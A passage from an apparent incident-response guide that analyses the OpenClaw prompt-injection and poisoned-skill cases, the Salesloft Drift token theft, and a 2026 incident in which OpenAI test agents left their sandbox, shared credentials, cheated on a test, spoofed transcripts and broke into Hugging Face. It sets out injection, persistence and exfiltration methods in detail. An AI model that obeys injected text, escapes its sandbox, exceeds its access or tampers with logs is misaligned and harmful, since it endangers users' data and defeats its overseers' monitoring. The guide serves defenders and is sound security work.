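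OpenClaw runs commands all day, and McCauley and colleagues point out that many of its tools are the same command-line tool with different arguments, so an alert on every process would be useless. A team could limit the rule to commands that download a script and run it immediately, or that read the file of stored keys. Some developers have legitimate reasons to download and immediately run scripts, so those alerts will still need checking.

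Configuration changes occur in fewer of the cases, but they should be rare in normal use, so each alert deserves more attention. A rule could flag changes to the settings for command approval, isolation and chat connections, and to the instruction files described below. In February, MITRE listed its countermeasures for configuration changes as "Still Under Investigation", which is a good reason to at least detect them.

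Four cases are a small sample. They show which attacks interested researchers during ten days, and criminals may prefer others.

### From a malicious skill to stolen keys

In the poisoned-skill case, the researcher published a skill called "What Would Elon Do?". Its malicious instructions were in a secondary file, and the registry's web page didn't display every file. When a user installs such a skill, a web proxy may record the download and endpoint monitoring may record new files in the skills folder, but installing a harmless skill would produce the same records.

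The user then asked "what would Elon do?", and the agent read all the skill's files, including the hidden instructions. An agent trace that stored file contents would record this step. Following the instructions, the agent asked for permission to run a command that contacted the researcher's server. The user agreed, probably because the server's address resembled the registry's own. An investigator would need the approval record to include that address.

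Next, a process started and an outbound connection opened. Endpoint monitoring could record the process start with the full command, and the connection would appear in the proxy or DNS log. The demonstration stopped there, and the server only displayed a warning.

This test ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because it can use the same kind of skill as OpenClaw. The web-page case, which McCauley and colleagues demonstrated at the security company HiddenLayer, is the best account of what a command could do next on OpenClaw itself. The page contained text that imitated the markers OpenClaw uses to separate the user's words, tool results and the model's reasoning. When a user asked for a summary of the page, the model ran a script from the researchers' site without asking for approval.

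The script added instructions to HEARTBEAT.md, a file of tasks that OpenClaw checks every 30 minutes by default and includes in the system prompt of each new conversation. A log of file changes would show the edit, though a team may have to set its endpoint software to watch the file's folder. From then on, the agent visited the researchers' server for new tasks, leaving regular outbound connections in the network log.

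One of those tasks was a command that read the stored keys and sent them to the server as part of a web address. The process record would contain the command, and the network log would contain another connection to the same site. As with EchoLeak, only decrypted web traffic would show the stolen keys.

The researchers also used an injection to change the agent's memory, so it answered in capital letters in every later conversation. OpenClaw keeps memory in a text file, so each memory write also changes that file. The file record gives the time of the write, but an investigator needs the trace to find which web page or message caused it.

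McCauley and colleagues say OpenClaw never asked for permission to run a tool, but MITRE's record of the one-click link describes a script that turned off a setting for approving dangerous commands. The setting evidently existed, so the most likely explanation is that it didn't apply in HiddenLayer's default installation. A company should test whether the version its staff use asks for approval.

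### Three of MITRE's assignments

MITRE tagged O'Reilly's prompts in the control panel as LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001). But MITRE also describes him as prompting the agent "directly through the control interface", which fits the Direct form (AML.T0051.000). The error could waste a responder's time by leading them to search emails and web pages, as they would for an indirect injection, instead of the panel's chat history and access log.

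The last steps listed in the same case are ones the researcher "could have" taken with the keys he found, namely stealing conversations, altering the chat history and sending messages in the user's name. These are reasonable predictions, but they would be unsupported under the grading used earlier. Anyone counting techniques across ATLAS cases would count them the same as the steps he actually took.

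In the web-page case, MITRE assigned Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) to the change in HEARTBEAT.md, which the evidence supports. It assigned AI Agent Context Poisoning: Thread (AML.T0080.001) to the effect on new conversations, but MITRE defines thread poisoning as lasting for the rest of one thread. Here the instructions reached every new thread because they were in a file, so deleting the poisoned conversation would not have stopped them.

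MITRE's investigation cites the poisoned skill's more than 4,000 downloads in an hour as a sign of false trust. According to the ATLAS record, the researcher used a script to raise that number, so it isn't an estimate of how many people installed the skill.

### The attack that did happen

Criminals were publishing malicious skills while MITRE was preparing its report. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Koi Security audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Of these, 335 used fake prerequisites to install Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs. Koi named the campaign ClawHavoc. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), the targets included API keys, cryptocurrency wallets, browser passwords and cloud credentials.

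Estimates of the number of malicious skills vary with the date and the sample. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, cites a Bitdefender finding that about 17% of the skills it analysed carried malicious code. Conscia, a consultancy, reports that later scans found more than 800 malicious skills. Neither figure measures the number of victims.

ClawHavoc used malicious skills, but it may not count as AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110). Under MITRE's current definition, a package that only delivers ordinary malware may fit better under the separate entry for malicious packages (AML.T0011.001). The distinction helps with detection because antivirus software can recognise Atomic Stealer, whereas the hidden instructions in "What Would Elon Do?" were plain text directing the agent to run a common command.

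### Why deleting the message isn't enough

Deleting the conversation in which OpenClaw read the malicious page leaves the attacker's instructions in HEARTBEAT.md, and the agent will read them again within half an hour. Restarting the gateway doesn't remove them either. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) tests for this kind of persistence by planting a payload, restarting the gateway to clear the conversation, and then making a harmless request to see whether the payload still has an effect.

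An attacker can also create several ways back in. In Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?*, injected content made the agent add an attacker-controlled chat connection. The researchers also altered SOUL.md, another file in the system prompt, and used scheduled tasks to reinforce the change. If a responder restores SOUL.md but leaves the scheduled tasks, the malicious text may return.

Memory is the hardest part to clean. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes attackers disguising harmful rules as the user's habits or preferences. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored text from web pages, users and skills in the same way, with no trust level or expiry date. The memory file therefore wouldn't show whether a line telling the agent to copy invoices to a certain address came from the owner or an attacker.

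*Taming OpenClaw* (2026) proposes returning the agent to a saved checkpoint. This works only if the checkpoint is older than the attack, because a later one would restore the malicious rule. The table lists what to compare before restarting the agent.

| Item | Why it can outlast the message | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| HEARTBEAT.md and SOUL.md | OpenClaw loads them into new conversations | A saved copy, which should match exactly |
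| Settings and chat connections | They apply to every conversation | The settings the company approved |
| Scheduled tasks | They can repeat a change after someone reverses it | A list of tasks that the owner recognises |
| Memory | OpenClaw reloads it in later conversations | The last backup from before the attack, line by line |
| Installed skills | They remain after the registry removes the listing | The copy that someone reviewed, including every file |

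The responder should first stop the gateway and its scheduled tasks, then copy all of these files as evidence. Comparing hashes with the backup is a quick and reliable check for files that seldom change. The memory file's hash will nearly always differ from the backup's because the agent writes ordinary notes there, so someone has to read the new lines, ask the owner about them, and look for the conversation that produced each one. Deleting a line that nobody can explain is safer than keeping it.

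The responder should use the files on disk for the comparison rather than the control panel, because McCauley and colleagues found that the panel could show a web-browsing tool as disabled when it was enabled. Older installations may also have files in a folder named after Clawdbot, so the responder should check that folder too. Skills should be compared with a reviewed copy rather than a fresh download from ClawHub, since the listing may also be malicious.

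If the attacker ran a command on the computer, cleaning OpenClaw's files isn't enough, because the command could have changed anything the user's account could change. The team should rebuild the machine unless it has a full record of what ran, and should replace the stored keys either way. Afterwards, it can repeat the restart test with a few ordinary requests and watch for unexpected commands or connections.

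*Your Agent, Their Asset* found that locking the files in advance cut successful injections by up to 97% but blocked the agent's legitimate updates at nearly the same rate. For a company, locking the settings and skills while backing up memory daily seems a sensible compromise.

### Changes to OpenClaw and ClawHub

The project fixed the specific flaws quickly. Version 2026.1.29 closed the one-click flaw, CVE-2026-25253, which Conscia lists with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. The developers also fixed the fault that had let O'Reilly past the login. But users have to install the fixes themselves. In early February, McCauley and colleagues counted more than 17,000 gateways reachable from the internet and estimated that about a third of exposed servers ran versions older than the one-click fix. The one-click attack also worked on gateways that weren't exposed, because the victim's browser made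 the connection.

The registry's problem took longer to address. ThaiCERT reported on 4 February that the developers couldn't review the large number of submitted skills in time. Two days later, Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) mentioned a partnership with VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. These scans should work better against known malware like Atomic Stealer than against hidden instructions.

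Security Boulevard (2026) reports that version 2026.4.23 blocked another route for prompt injection, through the message data that chat apps pass to the agent. It adds that no standard governs how such data should reach a model. In July, MITRE still cited OpenClaw's registry as an example of registries that may be "largely unregulated" and contain many poisoned tools. Companies that allow skills should therefore keep their own list of reviewed skills.

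### Which events would have raised an alert

The answers assume a company laptop with endpoint monitoring and ordinary rules for malware and unfamiliar websites, but none specific to OpenClaw. Only the ClawHavoc rows describe a criminal campaign.

| Event | Log source | Closest technique | Would an alert have fired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHavoc: a user installs a malicious skill | Web proxy; file records on the laptop | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Agent Tool (AML.T0010.005) | Probably not. It looks like any other skill |
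| ClawHavoc: a fake prerequisite installs Atomic Stealer | Process and malware records | User Execution: Malicious Package (AML.T0011.001) | Probably, if the antivirus software recognised that version |
| Control panel: a stranger gets past the login | Access log of the proxy in front of the panel | Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049) | No. The gateway treated the visitor as local |
| Control panel: the stranger reads stored keys | Possibly none | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0083) | No |
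| Poisoned skill: the agent runs a command after approval | Agent trace; process records | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Probably not. The command was a simple web request |
| One-click link: a script turns off approvals and isolation | Record of changes to settings | Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081); Escape to Host (AML.T0105) | No. A rule for these settings would have fired |
| Web page: the agent downloads and runs a script | Process records; web proxy | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Possibly. Some endpoint rules look for this pattern |
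| Web page: the script changes HEARTBEAT.md | Record of file changes | Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) | No. It is an ordinary text file |
| Web page: the agent collects tasks every 30 minutes | Network log | AI Agent (AML.T0108) | Possibly, if a rule covered new or unfamiliar sites |
| Web page: the agent sends the stored keys to the server | Process records; network log | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | Probably not, unless the company inspected decrypted traffic |
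| Memory test: an injection changes the agent's memory | Record of file changes; agent trace | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (AML.T0080.000) | No. The agent often writes to this file |

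## Salesloft Drift: customer data taken with a chat agent's stolen tokens

An attacker who copies an agent's token can use the agent's access without going through the agent. In August 2025, an attacker used stolen tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent, to take data from many companies. Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors, and many also connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of customers, sales and support requests.

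When an administrator connects Drift to Salesforce, Salesforce issues an OAuth access token that lets Drift work with the data the administrator has approved. It can also issue a refresh token for obtaining new access tokens. Drift, or anyone else who has the tokens, can then access that data without a password or login code. Salesloft, which owned Drift, kept the tokens on its own servers.

### From Salesloft's code to its customers' data

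According to notices in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, downloaded code and added a guest user. The attacker then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and took customers' tokens. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) connects the two steps by noting that Salesloft kept deployment secrets in GitHub. CyberScoop reported in September 2025 that Salesloft hadn't explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

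*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's threat intelligence group, reports that the attacker exported data from Salesforce customers from 8 August until at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to a later article in The Hacker News (2025). The 700 may include organisations that had no data stolen, and the 22 are only those that spoke publicly.

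Salesloft first said that the breach didn't affect customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google reported that the attacker had also used Drift Email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Google then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. A team that dealt only with Salesforce on 20 August would have left its other Drift credentials in place for at least eight days.

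### What Cloudflare found in its logs

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Drift on its website and Salesforce for customer support. Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of the incident with UTC times given to the second.

The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account at 22:14 on 12 August and listed the types of record in it. At 19:33 the next day, the attacker looked up the structure of support cases and ran a broad query on them. On 14 August, the attacker counted accounts, contacts and users, listed active users, and checked that the system was live rather than a test copy. The attacker also looked up Salesforce's limits on API use, presumably to stay below them.

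One of the counting queries, `SELECT COUNT() FROM Case`, returns only the number of support cases. Google also saw this query at other victims. The attacker ran it against Cloudflare on 16 August and again on 17 August, then started an export through Salesforce's Bulk API, which is meant for large amounts of data. The export took 3 minutes and 22 seconds and contained the text of Cloudflare's support cases, but no attachments.

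The attacker deleted the export job 24 seconds later. This removed the most obvious evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. Larsen and colleagues say the deletions didn't affect Salesforce's logs. Some victims may have had fewer logs to examine, since Unit 42 tells customers to check Salesforce's Event Monitoring logs "if enabled".

Google thinks the attacker mainly wanted more credentials, including AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues say the attacker searched the data after exporting it, which would leave nothing in a victim's logs. But Salesloft published a sample query that it said searched case records for secrets, and Salesforce could log that query. The attacker may well have done both. Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it saw no suspicious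 use of them.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, three days after the export. Cloudflare didn't learn that it was a victim until 23 August, when the two companies told it. Workday, another customer, learned of the problem the same day.

### Why ATLAS adds little

The attacker queried Salesforce directly from their own computers, so prompt injection and agent tool invocation don't apply. Nobody has reported a malicious prompt, and the attacker didn't need to deceive a model. The ATLAS entry for using a stolen application token (AML.T0091.000) fits, but its ATT&CK counterpart (T1550.001) is more useful because of its log sources. An ATLAS tag would mainly help a team that wants to count every incident involving an AI product.

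ATT&CK also separates stealing a token (T1528) from using it (T1550.001). The distinction matters in practice here because the theft happened at Salesloft, where customers couldn't see it, while the attacker used the tokens in the customers' own Salesforce accounts.

### Telling a stolen token from a hijacked agent

If an agent's account exports customer records, either someone has manipulated the agent, for example with a malicious email, or someone else has its token. The two cases need different fixes, because deleting the email does nothing about a stolen token, and an agent given a new token will read the email again if it is still there. The table below compares the usual signs of each.

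| Evidence | Hijacked agent | Stolen token |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trace | A tool call matches the action, and untrusted text often comes before it | No tool call matches the action |
| Sign-in records | The agent's account and app, in its usual pattern | The same account and app, often with a new session at an odd time |
| Source address | An address that the agent normally uses | Often an unfamiliar one. Against Cloudflare, the attacker used addresses at AWS and DigitalOcean, and Google also lists Tor exit nodes, which hide a user's location |
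| Client name | The agent's usual software | Often a script or another tool, such as `python-requests/2.32.4` or `Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0` |
| Query pattern | Limited to what the agent's tools allow, and often close to the wording of the injected text | Lists of record types, then counts, then a bulk export |

The source address was the best way to tell the attacker's connections from Drift's own. Salesloft published the addresses its own traffic came from and told customers to treat any other successful connection with a Drift token as suspect. A team needs that exact list because Drift and the attacker's first known address were both on AWS, so a rule that accepted any AWS address would have let the attacker in. Even the exact list would not catch an attacker who ran the queries from inside the vendor's systems.

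Client names are weaker evidence because the program making the request supplies its own name, and an attacker can copy the agent's. Many harmless scripts also use python-requests. Google and Cloudflare both list `Salesforce-CLI/1.0`, the name of a legitimate Salesforce tool, but Salesloft does not.

Query patterns can also be misleading, because an injected instruction could tell an agent with a general query tool to count records and export them. Some incidents involve both injection and stolen credentials, as when HiddenLayer researchers used a malicious web page to get OpenClaw's stored keys sent to their server. Anyone who used those keys later would leave no agent trace, but the trace from the original theft might still exist. A responder who finds a stolen token should also find out how it leaked.

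### When a missing trace is evidence

Suppose Salesforce records a query under an agent's account at 11:11, and the agent's trace has no tool call at that time. Either something other than the agent made the query, or the agent made it and the software failed to log it. The more often logging fails, the weaker the evidence that something else made the query.

For example, if an agent makes 10,000 calls to Salesforce a day and its software loses one trace in 1,000, about ten genuine calls a day will have no trace. A single unmatched query is therefore very weak evidence of a stolen token, but twenty in one session would be much stronger evidence, provided the software recorded the agent's other work during the same minutes. If all the traces from that period are missing, the logging system probably stopped working.

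Before an incident, a team can measure the loss rate by sending distinctive, harmless requests through the agent and looking for each one in both logs, much like the marked-file test for Copilot. It can also compare how many calls each log recorded over an ordinary week. Both checks need accurate clocks and traces that cover automatic retries and scheduled tasks. The agent should have a token that no other program uses, and the team should keep a copy of the traces where someone who takes over the agent can't delete them.

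If those checks pass, a run of unmatched queries makes it reasonable to infer that someone used the token outside the agent. If the queries also came from an address the vendor doesn't use, the records show that use directly, and the grade can be "observed".

Drift's customers probably couldn't make the full comparison, because Drift ran on Salesloft's systems. Cloudflare's account is based on its own and Salesforce's records rather than on traces from Drift. Cloudflare notes that logs of traffic between two outside companies can be hard to capture. A company that buys an agent from a vendor should ask for the agent's traces in the contract, or at least for a list of its source addresses.

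### What the inventory has to contain

Saul (2025) leads an AWS team that helps customers during incidents. In his slides, *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, he says that the accounts, keys and tokens that AI systems create never appear in the inventories responders use. He recommends recording each one's permissions, normal behaviour, owner and business function, together with a tested procedure for revoking it. The next table adds some details that mattered in the Drift case, with example entries for a company that uses Drift on its website.

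| What to record | Example entry | Use in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Every credential the agent has | Salesforce and Drift Email tokens, a Salesforce user account, API keys for other products | Nobody revokes one and forgets the rest |
| Where each credential is stored | Salesloft's AWS account | The team knows which vendor's breach affects it |
| What it can reach | Support cases, contacts and users | The team can start estimating the loss |
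| Who can revoke it, and on which page | Customer or vendor for OAuth tokens, customer only for API keys | Nobody waits for the wrong company to act |
| Normal behaviour | Published addresses, usual client name and daily volume | A rule can detect misuse |
| Owner and deputy | Two named people who may switch it off without asking | Someone can act at night |
| What stops without it | Website chat, with a contact form as the substitute | The owner already knows the cost |
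| Last use and last revocation test | Two dates | The team can remove unused credentials and trust the procedure |

SpecterOps argues that most customers probably saw Drift as an approved Salesforce app and never considered that their security now depended on Salesloft's cloud, which is why the storage row is included. The row on who can revoke a credential is based on Salesloft's notices. Salesloft invalidated the OAuth tokens itself, but customers who had connected other products with API keys had to revoke those keys in each product.

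The inventory is useful only if an alert comes early enough. Revoking the token ten minutes after the bulk export began would have been too late for Cloudflare, because the export took less than four minutes. But the attacker first logged in more than 21 hours before querying the support cases, so an alert about the unfamiliar IP address would have given Cloudflare plenty of time to respond. Restricting each integration to approved IP addresses, as Cloudflare recommends, is better still, because a stolen token would not work from anywhere else.

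Revoking the access token may not be enough, because a refresh token can be used to get another and an open session may continue. Cloudflare disabled the Drift user account, revoked the app's client ID and secrets, and removed all Salesloft software. After revoking access, responders should try the old credential to confirm that it fails, as Cline learned to do.

### What revocation breaks, and what it doesn't fix

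After the first revocation, administrators had to log in again to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, and Salesloft's first notice told them how. Mandiant, the Google-owned company that investigated for Salesloft, later dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. Customers who reconnected immediately may therefore have given a new token to a vendor whose systems were still unsafe. It would have been wiser to wait until Salesloft could explain how the attacker got in.

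Salesforce then cut Drift off from Slack and its marketing product Pardot, as well as from its main service. It also disconnected Salesloft's separate sales platform as a precaution, although Salesloft reported no malicious activity there. The platform's users could still make calls and book meetings, but their activity no longer reached Salesforce. Automation rules that needed Salesforce data didn't run, and sales forecasts became stale or unavailable. Salesloft had to help each customer reconcile its Salesloft and Salesforce records before switching the connection back on. Drift was offline from 5 to 16 September, so the chat window disappeared from customers' websites.

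Saul warns that a badly planned containment step can do more damage than the attacker. That is a good reason to estimate the disruption beforehand, but a weak reason to leave a stolen token active. Losing website chat for eleven days is inconvenient, but a contact form can replace much of it.

Revocation also doesn't recover the stolen data. Larsen and colleagues advise victims to search their Salesforce records for passwords and keys and replace any they find. They suggest TruffleHog, a program that searches text for such secrets. Cloudflare saw its attacker use the same program. This work can take months. IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026) quotes Cory Michal of the security company AppOmni as saying that secrets in the stolen data remain valid until each customer replaces them. Grubhub, a food delivery company, confirmed a breach and extortion demands in January 2026,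 and reporters traced the attack to data from the Drift theft. In February, Salesforce still hadn't let the Drift app reconnect.

### Similar thefts in 2026

The closest parallel involved Context AI, whose Office Suite lets people use AI agents to make documents and spreadsheets, according to its *Security Update* (2026). Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) quotes Context AI's conclusion that an attacker used a stolen OAuth token to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web hosting company. Vercel wasn't a Context AI customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. An inventory based on purchasing records would have missed that token, so a team should start its inventory from the list of authorised apps in Google Workspace, Salesforce and similar services.

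The same method worked in June against Klue, a market intelligence platform rather than an AI agent. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) reports that the attackers got in with a long-unused credential from an abandoned prototype, then added code that collected customers' OAuth tokens. Two days later, Klue sent an alert that didn't identify the affected customers. Staff at Huntress, a security company, began receiving extortion emails on 16 June. Poireault's *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (2026) reports that at least five security companies had confirmed they were affected.

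Some later thefts had a different purpose. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes hackers stealing AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", which means using AI models at someone else's expense. *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) concerns keys belonging to 1.4% of a coding tool's users. Such keys need revoking just as quickly, but the first sign of theft may be an unexpected bill.

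### Which events would have raised an alert

Google and Cloudflare published no ATT&CK identifiers, so the techniques below are the nearest matches. The answers for Salesforce assume ordinary rules for malware and failed logins, but no rules for connected apps.

| Event | Log source | Closest ATT&CK technique | Would an alert have fired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to June: the attacker downloads Salesloft's code | Salesloft's GitHub audit log | Data from Information Repositories: Code Repositories (T1213.003) | No known alert |
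| The attacker takes customers' tokens from Drift's AWS account | Salesloft's AWS logs | Steal Application Access Token (T1528) | No known alert before the thefts. Customers couldn't see this step |
| 9 August: the attacker reads email with Drift Email tokens | Google Workspace logs | Email Collection: Remote Email Collection (T1114.002) | No known alert at the time. Google confirmed the access on 28 August |
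| 9 August: the attacker tries an invalid Cloudflare API token | Cloudflare's API log | Use Alternate Authentication Material: Application Access Token (T1550.001), attempted | No known alert. One failed check is common |
| 12 August: the attacker logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account | Salesforce login history | Use Alternate Authentication Material: Application Access Token (T1550.001) | No. A rule using Drift's published addresses would have fired |
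| 12 to 14 August: the attacker lists record types and checks API limits | Salesforce API and query logs | Cloud Service Discovery (T1526) | No. Each request was valid |
| 14 August: the attacker lists active users | Salesforce query log | Account Discovery: Cloud Account (T1087.004) | No. A rule for queries new to this account might have fired |
| 13 and 17 August: the attacker queries and then exports support cases | Salesforce query and Bulk API logs | Data from Information Repositories: Customer Relationship Management Software (T1213.004) | No. A rule for large exports would have fired on 17 August, probably too late |
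| 17 August: the attacker deletes the export job | Salesforce's remaining logs | Indicator Removal (T1070) | No. A rule for jobs deleted soon after an export would have fired |
| The attacker searches the stolen text for keys | None for searches on the attacker's own computers | Unsecured Credentials (T1552) | No. Victims could only look for later use of those keys |

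## The Hugging Face intrusion: agents acting without an outside attacker

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The agents found and used other people's credentials without anyone telling them to, whereas in the Drift case an attacker stole an agent's tokens. Hugging Face didn't find out who the intruder was until nine days after the break-in began.

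### What Hugging Face saw

On Saturday 11 July, an uploaded dataset made the Hugging Face server processing it reveal its own credentials. Later that day, another dataset made a server run commands. The agents used what they collected to reach other groups of servers, the company's internal network and its private source code. The last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut off network access.

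Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits AI-assisted detection with correlating the signals that revealed the intrusion. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company's longer account of 27 July describes signals from several tools, including the SIEM, but nobody raised their severity or connected them while the intrusion was spreading. Both accounts can be true if the correlation came late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

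On 16 July, Hugging Face said the intruder was an autonomous agent system running an unknown model. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the later finding that the only customer content involved was five datasets, apparently linked to the test. The agents also read records of search queries.

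Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, mostly from the agents' own logs. It retrieved those logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base, then matched them with its own server records. Few victims will obtain an intruder's logs. Much of the data was also encoded, and noze reports that a simple log search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. A team that replaced only those credentials would have left most of the stolen ones working.

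The company first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands it submitted. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. A response team that plans to use AI should choose such a model in advance and test it on records from a past attack.

### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

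In the test, ExploitGym, agents must find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI gave the agents no direct internet access, but they could download software through an internal package service. They found flaws in that service and used it to reach the internet. They also used the service as a message board to share credentials and methods.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes two earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the package service failed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service.

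The June alert worked, and people investigated it promptly, but they chose the wrong response. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to act sooner. It now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That is a good rule for a runbook because it tells responders what to do when the evidence is unclear.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July, another alert flagged unusual use of internal accounts, and OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours later. The next day, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found an OpenAI hostname and the same storage account during its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced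 the connection on 21 July.

Responders can prepare for this kind of comparison by listing every credential they replace and every unfamiliar hostname or account. Two companies can compare hashes of long random tokens without revealing the tokens.

Responders also had to clean up after agents running more than one model. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used it to regain administrator access. Responders terminated six programs the agents had created, disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts.

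### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate on its premises for six days. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

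Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the account of the June warning and the decision to continue, and for the claim that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

Greenblatt also says that agents tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. The 7% figure and OpenAI's statement may concern different records, but either way responders need to check an agent's transcript against the receiving system's log.

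### Mapping techniques without an attacker

Most of the Hugging Face intrusion fits ATT&CK easily. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the moves as familiar and the operator's speed and autonomy as new. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, matches each stage of the intrusion to detection rules it already offers. This shows that suitable rules existed, but not that they would have led anyone to act in time.

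As in the invented email trace, responders can use a technique name to describe the behaviour without asserting that an adversary was behind it. They can record the source of the instruction and the purpose separately. The next table shows how well the evidence published by the end of August supports some claims about this incident.

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone or something used Hugging Face's credentials without permission | Observed | Hugging Face's logs and the agents' logs agree |
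| OpenAI's agents did this | Observed | Credentials, a hostname and a storage account match in two investigations |
| Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face | Inferred | Investigators reported no such instruction, but some transcripts were unreliable |
| The agents wanted to do better on the test | Inferred | Their messages and targets fit this purpose |
| The agents meant to harm Hugging Face | Unsupported | No published record establishes it |

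On 16 July, Hugging Face could have graded only the first claim as observed, though it reasonably called the intruder an attacker. An incident record worded "an unidentified actor used this credential to read these files" would have stayed correct after 21 July, whereas "criminals stole our data" would have needed rewriting.

The agents' purpose remained uncertain even though their reasoning was available. OpenAI and Hugging Face think the agents were after test solutions, while noze's account of the METR report says they mainly wanted to understand how the scoring program worked. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may well be right, but Hugging Face still had to remove the agents' access and replace its credentials. A technique identifier also doesn't establish whether OpenAI broke the law.

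An investigator who reads only one agent's trace could also mistake another agent's message for an outside attack. OpenAI says messages from other agents led some of its agents away from their assigned tasks. If a trace shows such a message followed by a matching action, it would look like indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001). The investigator would have to find out who wrote the message before looking for an outside attacker.

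### The October 2026 key practices

On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance for such cases, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The guidance uses the term "super intelligence (SI) agents", but its definition, a generative model with software that gives it tools, fits AI agents in general. The practices are voluntary and build on NIST's existing response guide. The examples below for practices 3 to 10 come from a summary by lawyers in the National Law Review.

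| Stage | Practice | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Limit agents' access, and build a way to stop them quickly |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | Set severity scores, run drills and accept reports from outsiders |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Watch the model, its software, the host computer and the network |
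| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors | Test attacks on the monitors, and keep agents away from logs |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Keep time-stamped logs that agents can't alter, including rejected tool calls |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Stop affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls catch it |
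| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Share timelines and transcripts with their responders |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Make legally required reports, then consider voluntary ones |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publish what the organisation has learned |

To monitor agents, an organisation should first define what each one may do, since otherwise nobody can tell which activity is unexpected. It should also place "canaries", traps that raise an alert when an agent leaves its boundary. AI-based monitors need protection too, because the output they read may contain text meant to manipulate them.

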